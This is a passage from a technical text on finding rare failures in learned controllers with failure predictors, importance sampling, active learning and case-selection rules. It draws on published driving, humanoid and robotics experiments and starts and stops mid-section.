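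The main test covered 19 chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error. For most of these tests, the researchers could calculate p directly from the model's output probabilities, whereas a driving simulator would need many repeated runs. The line also depends on only ten requests. The smaller and larger sets of requests came from the same distribution, so the forecasts do not cover users who change their requests after seeing how the model responds.

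## Learning to predict which cases will fail

Splitting and the cross-entropy method have nothing to guide them when a simulator reports only pass or fail. A tester can then train a failure predictor, a model that produces an estimate f̂(x) of the failure probability f(x) of a scenario x without running the simulation. A prediction takes a tiny fraction of the time of a simulation run, so the tester can score thousands of scenarios and simulate only the few with the highest estimates.

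### Inputs, labels and too few failures

The predictor's input is the list of numbers that describes a scenario, such as the five settings at the crossing. Its label y is the outcome of one run, 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. A neural network learns by reducing the average of

−y ln f̂(x) − (1 − y) ln(1 − f̂(x))

over all recorded runs. Every label is 0 or 1, but this average is lowest when f̂(x) equals the true probability f(x), so enough data would give the right answer.

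When few runs fail, a network can reach a low average error by calling nearly everything safe. The usual remedy is to rebalance the data, either by giving failures more weight or by copying them. Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, copied failures to train a predictor for a program that misreads 6.8% of handwritten digits. Ten copies of each known failure raised their share of the training data to roughly 42%. The predictor flagged 627 of 10,000 images, and the program misread 153 of those, a precision (the share of selected cases that fail) of 24%, against 6% for random selection. Its recall (the share of all failing cases that it selected) was only 23%.

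Rebalancing also inflates the predicted probabilities. Training on ten copies of each failure multiplies the predicted odds of failure by ten, so a predicted 50% corresponds to a true probability of about 9%. The ranking of the scenarios stays the same.

Copying the failed runs doesn't help when there are almost none. The simulated humanoid described earlier would fall only about three times in 300,000 runs, and a predictor trained on 100,000 copies of each fall would memorise three starting poses. If the simulator reports how close each run came to failure, the tester can train the predictor to estimate that number instead, as *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) suggests.

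### Learning from weaker versions

A controller fails often while it is still learning, so Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained their predictor on runs recorded during the controller's own training, which required no extra simulation. Each record holds the scenario x, the outcome, and a description θ of the controller version at the time, covering how far training had progressed and, where relevant, how much random noise the training procedure added to its actions. The researchers discarded the earliest runs, in which the controller failed very often, and kept the last 150,000 for a driving task and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

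A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose the failure probability splits into two factors,

f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ),

where g describes how difficult the scenario is and h how weak the controller is. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the finished one, the same number of runs contains 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn g. The predictor may still get h badly wrong for the finished controller. That does no harm to the search, because multiplying every prediction by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

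In the driving task, twelve numbers described the shape of a race track, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. The predictor was a small network with four layers. For the humanoid, the scenario was a starting pose, and failures were so rare that the researchers used a different design. It finds the 32 most similar poses in the training records and calculates

f̂(x) = (b + weight of the neighbours that fell) / (2b + weight of all 32 neighbours).

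Closer neighbours have more weight, and b is a constant set during training. For a pose unlike any in the records, all the weights approach zero and the prediction approaches one half. The search therefore treats unfamiliar poses as possible failures.

### Running the most suspicious scenario

The search draws n scenarios from the natural distribution, runs only the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats with fresh draws until the controller fails. With n = 1,000, the driving search needed a median of 5 runs to find a failure, compared with 1,000 for random testing. With n = 10,000, the humanoid search needed a median of 33 runs, compared with 110,000 for random testing. These medians are over five separately trained controllers.

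The saving in time is smaller. Random testing took 2.7 hours on average to find a driving failure, while the guided search took 1.1 minutes plus 5 minutes of training, making it 27 times faster. For a humanoid fall, random testing took 77 hours on average, while the guided search took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, making it 61 times faster. The predictors need to be trained only once, even if a tester wants to find many failures.

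The choice of n limits what any predictor can achieve. The largest of n failure probabilities is at most their sum, which averages nP, so the search needs at least 1/(nP) runs on average and never fewer than one. The table compares that minimum, calculated from the median failure rates, with the published results.

| Task | n | Median runs to a failure | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 100 | 23 | 10 |
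| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Driving | 10,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Humanoid | 1,000 | 173 | 110 |
| Humanoid | 10,000 | 33 | 11 |
| Humanoid | 100,000 | 11 | 1.1 |

The humanoid predictor came close to the best possible result at n = 1,000 but needed ten times the minimum at n = 100,000, so its ranking was much less reliable among the highest scores. A larger n still helped in both tasks.

Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the exact scenarios that had failed during training, starting with the most recent. Finding a failure this way took a median of 10,000 runs for the humanoid, and for one of the five controllers none of the old failures recurred. The finished controllers had mostly learned to handle the poses in those scenarios, but not all the similar ones that the predictor could find.

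### From one failure to a failure rate

A predictor can also supply the proposal distribution for importance sampling. The ideal proposal is proportional to c(x)p(x) if the scenario fully determines the outcome, as shown earlier, and to √f(x) × p(x) if the outcome also depends on chance.

The square root comes from minimising the variance. The part of the variance that depends on q is the average of w(x)²c(x, Z)². Since c is 0 or 1, c² = c, and averaging over the uncontrolled randomness Z replaces c with f(x). That leaves

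∫ p(x)² f(x) / q(x) dx.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a lower bound for this integral:

(∫ p√f dx)² = (∫ (p√f / √q) × √q dx)² ≤ ∫ p²f/q dx × ∫ q dx.

The last integral equals 1 because q is a probability distribution. The two sides are equal when p√f/√q is proportional to √q, that is, when q is proportional to p√f.

Suppose failures come in equal numbers from two groups of scenarios. Group A has a natural probability of 1 in 100,000, and the controller always fails in it. Group B is 100 times as common, and the controller fails in 1 of every 100 runs. A proposal proportional to f(x)p(x) divides the runs equally between the groups and needs about 4,950 runs for a relative error of 10%. A proposal proportional to √f(x) p(x) puts ten of every eleven runs in group B and needs only about 2,900, because extra runs are more useful in group B, where the outcome varies.

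In practice, the tester draws a scenario from p(x), keeps it with probability √f̂(x), and runs the controller only in the scenarios kept. Each has the importance weight

w(x) = A / √f̂(x),

where A is the average of √f̂ over the natural distribution. The tester can estimate A from predictions alone. A constant error in f̂ cancels out here too.

Uesato and colleagues measured how many runs each method needed to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three of its true value in 95% of repeated tests. Random testing needed 11,000 runs for driving and 510,000 for the humanoid. The predictor reduced these to 750 and 15,000, which is 14 and 34 times fewer. The standard is loose, since random testing meets it with enough runs to expect about five failures. The reductions are far smaller than in the search for failures, because a rate estimate has to cover every kind of failure. The researchers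 checked the estimates with 5 million random driving tests and 20 million humanoid tests, enough to expose any large region of failures that the estimates missed.

They then compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Even after 500,000 runs, the version random testing selected failed more than three times as often as the one selected with the predictor. Choosing the last version would not have solved the problem, because the failure rate did not fall steadily during training.

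### Do strong controllers fail where weak ones did?

The method depends on the finished controller failing in roughly the same scenarios as its predecessors. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides data on this for three other controllers. One parks a car, one keeps a humanoid upright, and one, DonkeyCar, steers from camera images. The researchers reran scenarios from the training logs on the finished controllers. The shares below follow from their published counts and failure rates.

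| Task | Failed in training, fails again | Passed in training, now fails | Share of final failures that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 39% | 0.5% | 31% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 4.1% | 57% |
| DonkeyCar | 62% | 6.4% | 44% |

In the humanoid and DonkeyCar tasks, scenarios that failed in training were ten times as likely to fail with the finished controller as those that passed, and in the parking task they were over 80 times as likely. But between a third and a half or more of the final failures occurred in scenarios that the controller had once handled. Some of these changes are probably noise, because random exploratory actions can cause failures during training, as Biagiola and Tonella note. The three finished controllers failed in 1.4% to 12.8% of these scenarios, so the data provide little evidence about a controller that fails once in 100,000 runs.

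Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, applied the DeepMind method to a car that brakes for an obstacle. The quality of the predictor varied widely with how training had gone. The controller did not improve steadily, so its earlier failures were sometimes a poor guide to its later ones. On average, the search still found a failure in 6 runs instead of 10,738 in a simple version of the task, and in 36 instead of 22,252 when the road had a patch of varying friction. In the simple version only the initial speed varied, so stepping through the speeds would probably have worked as well.

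The same study tested a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training failures. Drawing scenarios from it took an average of 4 runs per failure on the patchy road but 3,991 in the simple task, apparently because the training failures in that task lay too far from the new ones. Alternating between the mixture and the predictor, and refitting the mixture after each discovery, took an average of 5 runs per failure on the patchy road and 3 in the simple task. The mixture can also include failures from an expert or another simulator.

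The search can miss the finished controller's failures when they don't resemble those of earlier versions. Suppose early versions of the crossing controller hit pedestrians at dusk, and the finished version brakes correctly at dusk but has started to misjudge people who turn back. The search keeps running dusk scenarios and finds no failures, and a larger n only makes it concentrate more on those scenarios. The estimated failure rate will usually be too low as well, as with any proposal that rarely draws one of the failure regions.

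### Safeguards

As a precaution, the DeepMind team chose the best of n random draws instead of searching everywhere for the maximum of f̂, which keeps some variety in the scenarios. For rate estimates, the team's other precaution is that the tester can replace the square root of f̂(x) with another power, f̂(x)^α. A smaller α spreads the runs more widely, and α = 0 gives random testing.

The researchers also point out that a predictor trained on weaker controllers tends to overestimate the probability of failure. This helps only if the weaker controllers failed in more kinds of scenario than the finished one, because an overestimate by the same factor everywhere cancels out.

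The last safeguard is to run random testing alongside the guided method and use the estimate from random testing if it finds at least several failures. The combined test then needs at most twice as many runs as random testing alone. But if the random runs find no failures, the tester has to rely on the predictor, and any failure region the predictor misses would go undetected.

### Searching and simulating inside the predictor

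Software-testing researchers call a failure predictor a surrogate model because it stands in for the simulation, not the controller. Since each prediction takes little compute, a search can adjust a scenario thousands of times before the first simulation run. Indago, a tool by Biagiola and Tonella, starts from a scenario in which the controller failed during training. It calculates which setting has the most influence on f̂, changes that setting in the direction that raises the prediction, and repeats. Indago found 50% more failures than the DeepMind method of drawing and ranking scenarios. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends Indago with a second objective that rewards varied scenarios.

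The 50% advantage may include failures that were already known. Xu and colleagues point out that a search started from a known failure can return the same scenario, and that earlier comparisons counted this as a discovery. Their own count includes only scenarios that differ from every recorded failure.

Their own predictor uses much more of the training log. Indago learns from the scenario and the final outcome, and ignores everything between them. DreamTest trains a world model, a neural network that imitates the simulator and the controller together. Given a scenario, it generates an imagined run one step at a time. At each step it predicts the controller's action, the next internal state, the probability that the run ends there and the probability that such an ending is a failure. The score of one imagined run is the sum over all steps t of

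Pr(the run ends at t) × Pr(failure, if it ends at t),

and f̂(x) is the average over several imagined runs.

The next table gives precision averaged over all levels of recall, measured on outcomes from the finished controllers. A random ranking would have a score equal to the failure rate.

| Task | Numbers per scenario | Random ranking | World model | Plain neural network | Gaussian process | Polynomial |
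|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 24 | 0.014 | 0.120 | 0.061 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Humanoid | 47 | 0.066 | 0.198 | 0.149 | 0.148 | 0.177 |
| DonkeyCar | 24 | 0.128 | 0.422 | 0.235 | 0.247 | 0.304 |

The world model had the highest average in every task, although its lead over the polynomial on the humanoid could be due to chance. No predictor was accurate in absolute terms. In parking, even the world model's average precision was 12%, so most of the scenarios it ranked as dangerous were safe.

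Each method then chose 50 scenarios to simulate. With the better search algorithm for each task, a group of ten world models found 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 for DonkeyCar. The best alternatives found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8. In parking, the gain over random selection was large, since random selection found only 0.5 failures. The gain was smaller for DonkeyCar, where the failure rate was 12.8% and 50 random scenarios would contain about six failures. The world models found only about twice as many as that, and the best alternative found barely more.

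Predictors can fail badly outside their training data. On parking slots absent from the training log, the plain neural network had a 43% chance of scoring a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen pass, compared with 50% for random guessing and 63% for the world model.

### Choosing runs that improve the predictor

A predictor trained once on old records does not learn from the new runs. Active learning corrects this by choosing each run partly for what it will teach the model. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) do so in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, with a Gaussian process that learns from pass/fail results. For every scenario the model gives a failure probability f̂(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). Each round adds three runs:

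1. One where σ(x) is large, to explore.
2. One where f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + 0.1σ(x) is large. The first term peaks at f̂ = 0.5, the predicted boundary between success and failure.
3. One drawn from p(x) within the predicted failure region.

The first two rules favour scenarios that are likely under p(x), but that preference fades as the search continues, so the search eventually covers the less likely ones too.

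The researchers tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images from a landing aircraft. They described each scenario with two numbers, the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. Of 999 runs, 571 failed, whereas random testing would have produced about six failures. The estimated failure rate was 0.58% and settled after roughly 400 runs. Random testing would need about 17,000 runs to measure such a rate to within 10%. The developers were using the method to support US certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

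An artificial problem with two separate failure regions shows why the search needs all three rules. After 90 runs, the combined method had an average error of 4%. Sampling only the predicted failures gave 22%, and sampling only the boundary gave 94%, because boundary sampling kept refining the edge of one region and did not look for the other.

The failure rate for the runway system comes from the model's predictions on a grid of 500 by 500 scenarios, each weighted by p(x). Any error in the model therefore affects the estimate, and the true rate is unknown. The grid becomes impossible in higher dimensions, since eight settings would need 500⁸ points, or about 4 × 10²¹. The time needed to fit the Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs take 1,000 times as long. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, where 24 to 47 numbers described each scenario,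 the Gaussian process learned from only 2,000 or 3,000 of the recorded runs and did about as well as a plain neural network.

Neural networks avoid the cubic growth in computation, but an ordinary network does not provide σ(x). A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and the spread of its predictions can serve as σ(x). A common approximation is to train several networks separately and measure how much their predictions differ. Xu and colleagues averaged ten world models, which raised the number of new humanoid failures from 12.7 to 21.5, but they did not use the differences between the models' predictions to choose runs. Prediction is still harder for all of these models in more dimensions, because the recorded failures cover a smaller part of the scenario space.

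### Sampling near the boundary

A simpler form of active learning needs no uncertainty estimate. In *ROBOGATE* (2026), Kim tested a robot arm that picks up objects, with eight settings that included the object's mass, its friction and the number of obstacles. The first 10,000 runs covered the settings evenly. Kim then divided each of five continuous settings into ten bins, found for each one the range in which the arm succeeded 30% to 70% of the time, and drew another 10,000 runs from those ranges. Runs in these ranges are informative because their outcomes are the hardest to predict.

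The combined runs gave a simple formula for the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time with an object of mass m kilograms:

friction = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

The formula gives 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. Kim states 0.62 for the heavier object, which does not match the formula. An engineer can turn the formula directly into an operating limit.

Prediction improved slightly. The chance that the model scored a random failure above a random success rose from 75.4% to 78.0%. Kim reports 75.4% both for the first 10,000 runs and for 20,000 evenly spread runs, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing runs near the boundary.

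The method already has difficulty with eight settings. An even grid of 10,000 runs covers about 3.2 values per setting in eight dimensions, compared with 100 in two. Kim therefore looked for the boundary one setting at a time. This produces a box of ranges, but the real boundary is a curved surface inside that box. Only 31% of the second batch fell in the zone where the arm succeeded 30% to 70% of the time.

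The arm also followed a scripted program, not a learned controller, and failed in 67% of the first 10,000 runs. A controller that fails once in 100,000 runs would probably pass all 10,000, leaving no boundary between passing and failing cases to sample. The tester would have to start with weaker versions of the controller or a failure threshold that is easier to reach.

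## Selecting cases: the top k or everything above a cut-off

A failure predictor can score a million scenarios, but a tester may be able to run only a few hundred of them. Top-k selection ranks the scenarios by score and keeps the k highest, so the tester knows in advance how many runs are needed. The alternative is to keep every scenario that scores above a cut-off. If the cut-off is set well, the tester knows roughly what share of the selected scenarios will fail.

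### What selection is for

Selection matters most when the next step can be run on only a few cases. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) could run 2,000 simulations of a four-legged robot but only 30 tests on the robot itself. They picked 10 of those tests at random and the other 20 by score.

A reviewer also needs a short list of moments that show how the controller behaves in critical situations, because nobody can watch thousands of recorded runs. In training, selection determines what the controller learns from. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a training procedure that samples it evenly will rarely select an emergency stop.

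### Measures of salience

The selection score measures a case's salience, meaning how much it deserves attention. The predicted failure probability f̂(x) is the most direct measure, but it can only detect failures that resemble those in its training data. Three other measures need no recorded failures.

One measure for selecting cases is the rarity of an action. *Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) sorted millions of recorded driving moments into bins by acceleration and turning rate, then scored each moment by roughly one over the number of moments in its bin, so emergency braking scores high and steady driving scores low. This measure can miss the worst failures if a tester applies it to the controller's own actions, because a car that never detects a pedestrian keeps driving at constant speed, which is the most common action.

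Disagreement between models is another measure. Guillen-Perez trained five small networks to imitate human drivers, each on a different 80% of the recordings, and added up the variances of their output accelerations and turning rates. The variance in acceleration is 8.4 if the five outputs are −6, −5, 0, 0 and 1 metres per second squared, and zero if they are all the same. But any two of these networks share three quarters of their training data, so they can make the same mistake and the variance will stay low.

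The third measure uses the controller's own estimates of the future. Many learned controllers calculate an action value Q(s, a), the total reward they expect after taking action a in state s. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score a state by the gap between its best and worst action:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a.

Suppose braking before the crossing has a value of 10 and accelerating has a value of −90, so the gap is 100. On an empty road, the values might be 10 and 8, so the gap would be 2.

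The gap measures how much harm a mistake would do, whether or not the controller makes one. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) objects that the widest gaps tend to show a controller at its best, so they may not be a reliable guide to its limitations. Amir and Amir also point out that a poorly trained controller may not recognise an important state. If a controller hits the pedestrian because it underestimates the danger, the gap at that moment would be small.

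The measure also depends on which actions are available, since the worst one may be something no sensible controller would consider. *I Don't Think So* (2021) instead uses the gap between the best and second-best actions. If gentle braking has a value of 9 in the example above, the measure falls from 100 to 1. The paper also selects moments when two controllers choose different actions, which helps when comparing a new version with an old one.

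### Five clips for a human reviewer

Amir and Amir tested their measure on programs that play Ms. Pac-Man. Their algorithm processed 50 games and kept the five moments with the widest gaps, each in a clip of 40 time steps. It added a new moment to the list only if its gap was wider than the narrowest gap already on the list.

The study used three versions of the player, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people watched clips of two versions and chose one to play on their behalf. Their odds of choosing the better player were 2.4 times as high with the selected clips as with random ones, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were misleading because the best player seemed to take more risks early on.

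The most important moments often look alike, so Amir and Amir also tried a version that compares each new moment only with the most similar clip in the list. In a second experiment, with 48 people, the odds of choosing correctly between the two weakest players were 4.2 times as high with this version as with the original algorithm.

When people compared the players trained for 400 and 2,000 games, they were much more accurate with selected clips than with random ones but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers do not realise what a short summary leaves out. The task was to pick the better player, which is easier than finding a rare fault. Researchers still use the method as a baseline, for example in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

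### Six scores for driving data

Guillen-Perez compared salience measures by training driving controllers on more than 100,000 recorded scenarios and testing them in simulation on 1,000 others. Guillen-Perez did not cut off low-scoring moments but used the scores as sampling weights, so a moment with twice the score appeared about twice as often in training. Besides disagreement and rarity, the measures included one built from expert rules about abrupt movements, converging paths, road edges, lane position and the number of nearby road users. Each measure had one version for single moments and another for whole scenarios.

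| Salience measure | Collisions, moments weighted | Collisions, scenarios weighted | Success, moments weighted | Success, scenarios weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 8.0% | 11.5% | 74.5% | 72.0% |
| Disagreement | 5.5% | 8.5% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Rarity of the action | 6.5% | 9.0% | 79.5% | 78.5% |

With even sampling, the controller collided in 16.0% of scenarios, or 14.0% when its training also rewarded imitation of human drivers. The second figure is the fairer baseline because the controllers in the table were also trained with that reward. All six scores helped, but disagreement outperformed rarity by only about one standard error on 1,000 scenarios.

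The expert rules may have done worse because of how Guillen-Perez combined them. Lane position and abrupt movement made up 87% of the score, while converging paths, the most direct sign of a coming collision, made up 5%. Guillen-Perez also concludes that weighting whole scenarios improves long-term planning. The evidence is mixed, since this weighting increased the distance driven along the route for two of the three measures but lowered the success rate for all three.

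### A fixed k or a cut-off

Suppose a pool of a million scenarios contains 10 failures. At a certain cut-off, a predictor has a recall of 80% and flags 0.1% of safe scenarios by mistake. The tester then runs 8 failures and about 1,000 safe scenarios, and misses the 2 failures among the roughly 999,000 scenarios that weren't flagged.

The precision is only 0.8%, although the flagged cases are nearly 800 times as likely to fail as random ones. For a failure rate P, recall R and false-alarm rate F,

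precision = RP / (RP + F(1 − P)).

When failures are rare, false alarms dominate this formula. If 1% of the scenarios failed, the same predictor would have a precision of 89%. To reach 50% precision in the million scenarios, it could raise at most 8 false alarms.

Choosing k = 1,008 would select the same cases from this pool, but the two rules can select different cases when the pool changes. Suppose the next million scenarios include heavy rain, which raises the false-alarm rate to 1%. The cut-off then flags about 10,008 cases, still with 8 failures, so there are about ten times as many cases to test. Keeping k at 1,008 leaves the number of tests unchanged, but if the failures rank no higher than the other flagged cases, the list will contain only about 0.8 failures on average.

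A competition for software that selects tests for self-driving cars shows why precision alone is not enough. In *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025), five tools were given 36 test suites with 32,580 tests in total, and each tool decided how many to select. On the fifth of each suite held back for evaluation, the best tool, ITS4SDC, selected 68 tests on average, and 80% of them failed. DRVN's precision was close, at 74%, but it selected only 14 tests on average. Multiplying these averages gives about 55 failures found per suite for ITS4SDC and 10 for DRVN, out of roughly 69 failures. Random selection had a precision of 38%, so failures were common in these suites. Such high precision would be much harder to reach if failures were rare.

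### Setting the cut-off

A cut-off of 0.5 should give a precision of at least 50%, but only if the predictor is calibrated, meaning that half of the scenarios with a predicted failure probability of 0.5 fail. Predictors trained on rebalanced data exaggerate the risk unless the tester corrects for the rebalancing.

Conformal prediction lets a tester limit the false-alarm rate without calibrated probabilities or recorded failures. The tester scores n scenarios that the controller is known to handle and sets the cut-off at the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, counting from the lowest. A new safe scenario from the same distribution then exceeds the cut-off with a probability of at most δ. Limiting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% requires at least 999 safe scenarios.

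This guarantee doesn't cover recall, which the tester can measure only on known failures. If the predictor flags 8 out of 10 known failures, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 44% to 97%. This estimate holds only if those 10 are typical of the failures still to be found. If the same predictor helped to find those 10, its measured recall will be too high.

When each case has two scores, each score can have its own cut-off. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents a monitor for robots in operation that measures how unfamiliar the camera images are and how undecided the controller is between actions. An alarm that required both scores to exceed their cut-offs still predicted 91% of failures, and it raised far fewer false alarms than an alarm that required only one score to do so. The second alarm is more sensitive, so it suits robots whose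 failures could injure people or damage expensive equipment.

### Why the highest scores are often too high

A scenario can rank at the top because it is dangerous or because the predictor overestimates its danger. A larger pool is more likely to contain a large overestimate. Uesato and colleagues warn that the scenario with the highest predicted probability of failure may not have a high true probability.

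Suppose true danger follows a standard Gaussian distribution and the predictor adds an independent error with the same distribution. On average, half of any high score is then error. Among 1,000 scenarios, the top score will be about 4.6, and the true danger of that scenario about 2.3. Among a million, the top score will be about 6.9 and the true danger of that scenario only about 3.4, although the most dangerous scenario in the pool will be at about 4.9.

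A calibrated predictor has already corrected for this effect. But testers usually check calibration over the whole pool, where the few highest scores hardly affect the result. Errors also tend to be largest in scenarios unlike the predictor's training data, so the top of the list may contain many such scenarios. Running these cases can still be useful, but testers should not report the predicted scores as failure rates.

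Scores measured after a run can be too high for a similar reason if the simulator adds randomness, as in splitting.

### Why near-duplicates fill the list

Small changes to a scenario usually change its score very little. If the pedestrian in the highest-scoring scenario walks at 1.40 metres per second, the same scenario at 1.39 or 1.41 will score almost the same. If the pool contains 500 such neighbours, they can fill a top-100 list and leave out a different failure with a slightly lower score. A cut-off may include that failure, but it also includes all 500 neighbours.

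Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, attribute the problem with top-k selection to outdated scores. They studied which images to label next when training a classifier. Labelling one image changes the model and therefore the scores of the remaining images, but top-k selection uses the original ranking for the whole batch. In their experiments, the ranking became less accurate with every added image, especially among the highest scores.

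Their remedy is to draw cases at random, giving a case with score s a probability proportional to s^β. At β = 1, a case with a score of 0.9 is three times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 0.3, and at β = 4 it is 81 times as likely. A β of zero gives every case the same chance, and a very large β gives the top k. If only the order of the scores is reliable, the tester can use r^(−β) instead, where r is the case's rank.

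On a set of handwritten digits in which every image appeared four times, this method did better than top-k selection and almost as well as BatchBALD, which calculates how much the images in a batch overlap. Choosing 100 images out of 10,000 took 0.2 seconds, compared with about 90 minutes for BatchBALD. In failure search, a tester who wants to confirm the single most dangerous scenario still has reason to test the highest-scoring scenarios first. Kirsch and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to use top-k selection in practice, which is too strong for failure search because their scores measured how much a label would teach the model.

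Duplicates can also come from earlier batches. *SIMILAR* (2021) uses neighbouring video frames to show that a method can vary the cases within each batch yet keep returning to ones it has already covered. A selection rule therefore has to compare new candidates with all previous cases. *Active Learning Using Aggregated Acquisition Functions* (2026) treats diversity as a property of the whole batch, since a single case cannot be diverse.

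Parashar and colleagues combine a top-k list with a cut-off. They shortlist the scenarios that differ most from those already tested, keep those whose predicted severity exceeds a cut-off, and use clustering to vary the final selection. On a set of driving images, removing the clustering lowered their measure of coverage from 0.78 to 0.58. Removing the shortlist as well lowered it to 0.48 but raised the share of selected cases that failed from 24% to 32%. Selecting by severity alone found more failures, but they were more alike.

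### Intelligent resilience testing

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, measured how the cut-off affects a predictor that keeps learning from the cases it selects. They started with a neural network trained on the failures of a different controller, and chose each new test in one of two ways:

- With probability ε, draw a scenario from the natural distribution and run it whatever its score.
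- Otherwise, keep drawing scenarios until one scores above the cut-off, and run that one.

The second rule draws flagged scenarios in their natural proportions rather than favouring the highest scores, which makes the search less vulnerable to a few extreme overestimates. Yang and colleagues trained the network on the new results after every 5,000 tests, up to 150,000 tests. They then measured its precision and recall on 200,000 separate scenarios with known outcomes.

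The experiments used three tasks. In PredatorPrey, three predators must catch their prey on a map with two obstacles before time runs out. In CoopNavi, three agents must reach three landmarks without colliding. In both of these tasks, sixty numbers describe each scenario by giving the positions of everything on the map over the first five frames. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot must cross pits, stumps and grass without falling, and ten numbers set the lengths of the terrain segments.

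#### The effect of the cut-off

The first table shows results for PredatorPrey after 150,000 tests with a random share of 5%. The last two columns follow from the published precision and recall.

| Cut-off | Precision | Recall | Cases flagged in a pool with 1,000 failures | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.94 | 26,900 | 944 |
| 0.3 | 0.080 | 0.71 | 8,900 | 705 |
| 0.5 | 0.315 | 0.14 | 460 | 144 |

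Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 561 failures and takes about 15 extra runs for each. Lowering it further to 0.1 adds another 239, at about 75 extra runs each. These run counts are approximate because each row comes from a separately trained network.

The scores were far from true probabilities. The network was trained on equal numbers of failures and passes, and before the first test only 5.8% of the PredatorPrey scenarios scoring above the 0.5 cut-off failed.

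CoopNavi shows the same trade-off. With a random share of 20%, raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.7 increased precision from 0.17 to 0.94 and reduced recall from 0.88 to 0.14.

#### The effect of the random share

The next table uses a cut-off of 0.5. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Random share | PredatorPrey | CoopNavi | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any tests | 0.06, 0.56 | 0.14, 0.37 | 0.17, 0.41 |
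| 0% | 0.35, 0.10 | 0.77, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.32, 0.14 | 0.72, 0.44 | 0.45, 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.25, 0.24 | 0.64, 0.51 | 0.35, 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.15, 0.42 | 0.47, 0.67 | 0.23, 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.11, 0.52 | 0.43, 0.70 | 0.19, 0.53 |

Without random tests, recall in BipedalWalker fell from 0.41 to 0.22 after 25,000 tests and to 0.04 after 150,000. A feedback loop probably caused this drop. When the controller passes a flagged scenario, training lowers its score and those of similar scenarios, so some real failures fall below the cut-off. The search then stops running them, so the network gets no results that could raise their scores again.

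The extra tests also lowered the predictor's precision in that test, from 0.37 after 25,000 tests to 0.30 after 150,000. At the final precision, about 43% of all tests would fail if 5% were chosen at random, compared with 30% without random tests. In the other two tasks, random tests lowered the number of failures found per test but improved recall.

Yang and colleagues point out that any random share above zero guarantees that the search will eventually reach every kind of failure, but this can take a very long time. With a random share of 20%, 150,000 tests include 30,000 natural draws, which have a 74% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 scenarios.

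#### Small budgets

Retraining a whole network takes many tests, so Yang and colleagues also tried a mixture of three existing predictors. They used test results to adjust only each predictor's weight, with a correction for how the search chose its scenarios. The table gives average precision over all levels of recall, with a random share of 5% and a cut-off of 0.5 for the mixture.

| Task | Equal mixture, no tests | Adjusted mixture, 10,000 tests | Single retrained network, 10,000 tests |
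|---|---|---|---|
| PredatorPrey | 0.129 | 0.146 | 0.104 |
| CoopNavi | 0.468 | 0.541 | 0.213 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.195 | 0.223 | 0.208 |

The mixture's lead is less impressive than it looks, because one of its three predictors had learned from the controller under test. A tester with a small budget would not normally have such a predictor. In two of the tasks, the mixture was also ahead of the retrained network before the first test, when its predictors had equal weights. The experiment does show that the method can identify the best of several predictors, since the weight of the best one rose from a third to more than 0.9 in every task after 150,000 tests.

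#### Their advice

Yang and colleagues recommend a cut-off of 0.5 in all cases, with a random share of 20% for large budgets and 5% for small budgets that use the mixture. A tester who wants more failures per test can raise the cut-off or reduce the random share. But a very high cut-off slows the search, because the sampler must reject many scenarios before it finds one to run. Yang and colleagues also warn that a poor initial predictor will adapt slowly.

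These settings should be a starting point. For the single retrained network, a cut-off of 0.3 and a random share of 5% gave the highest average precision in CoopNavi, by a small margin. A cut-off of 0.5 can also mean different things for different predictors, depending on how each was trained.

### Matching the rule to the budget and the purpose

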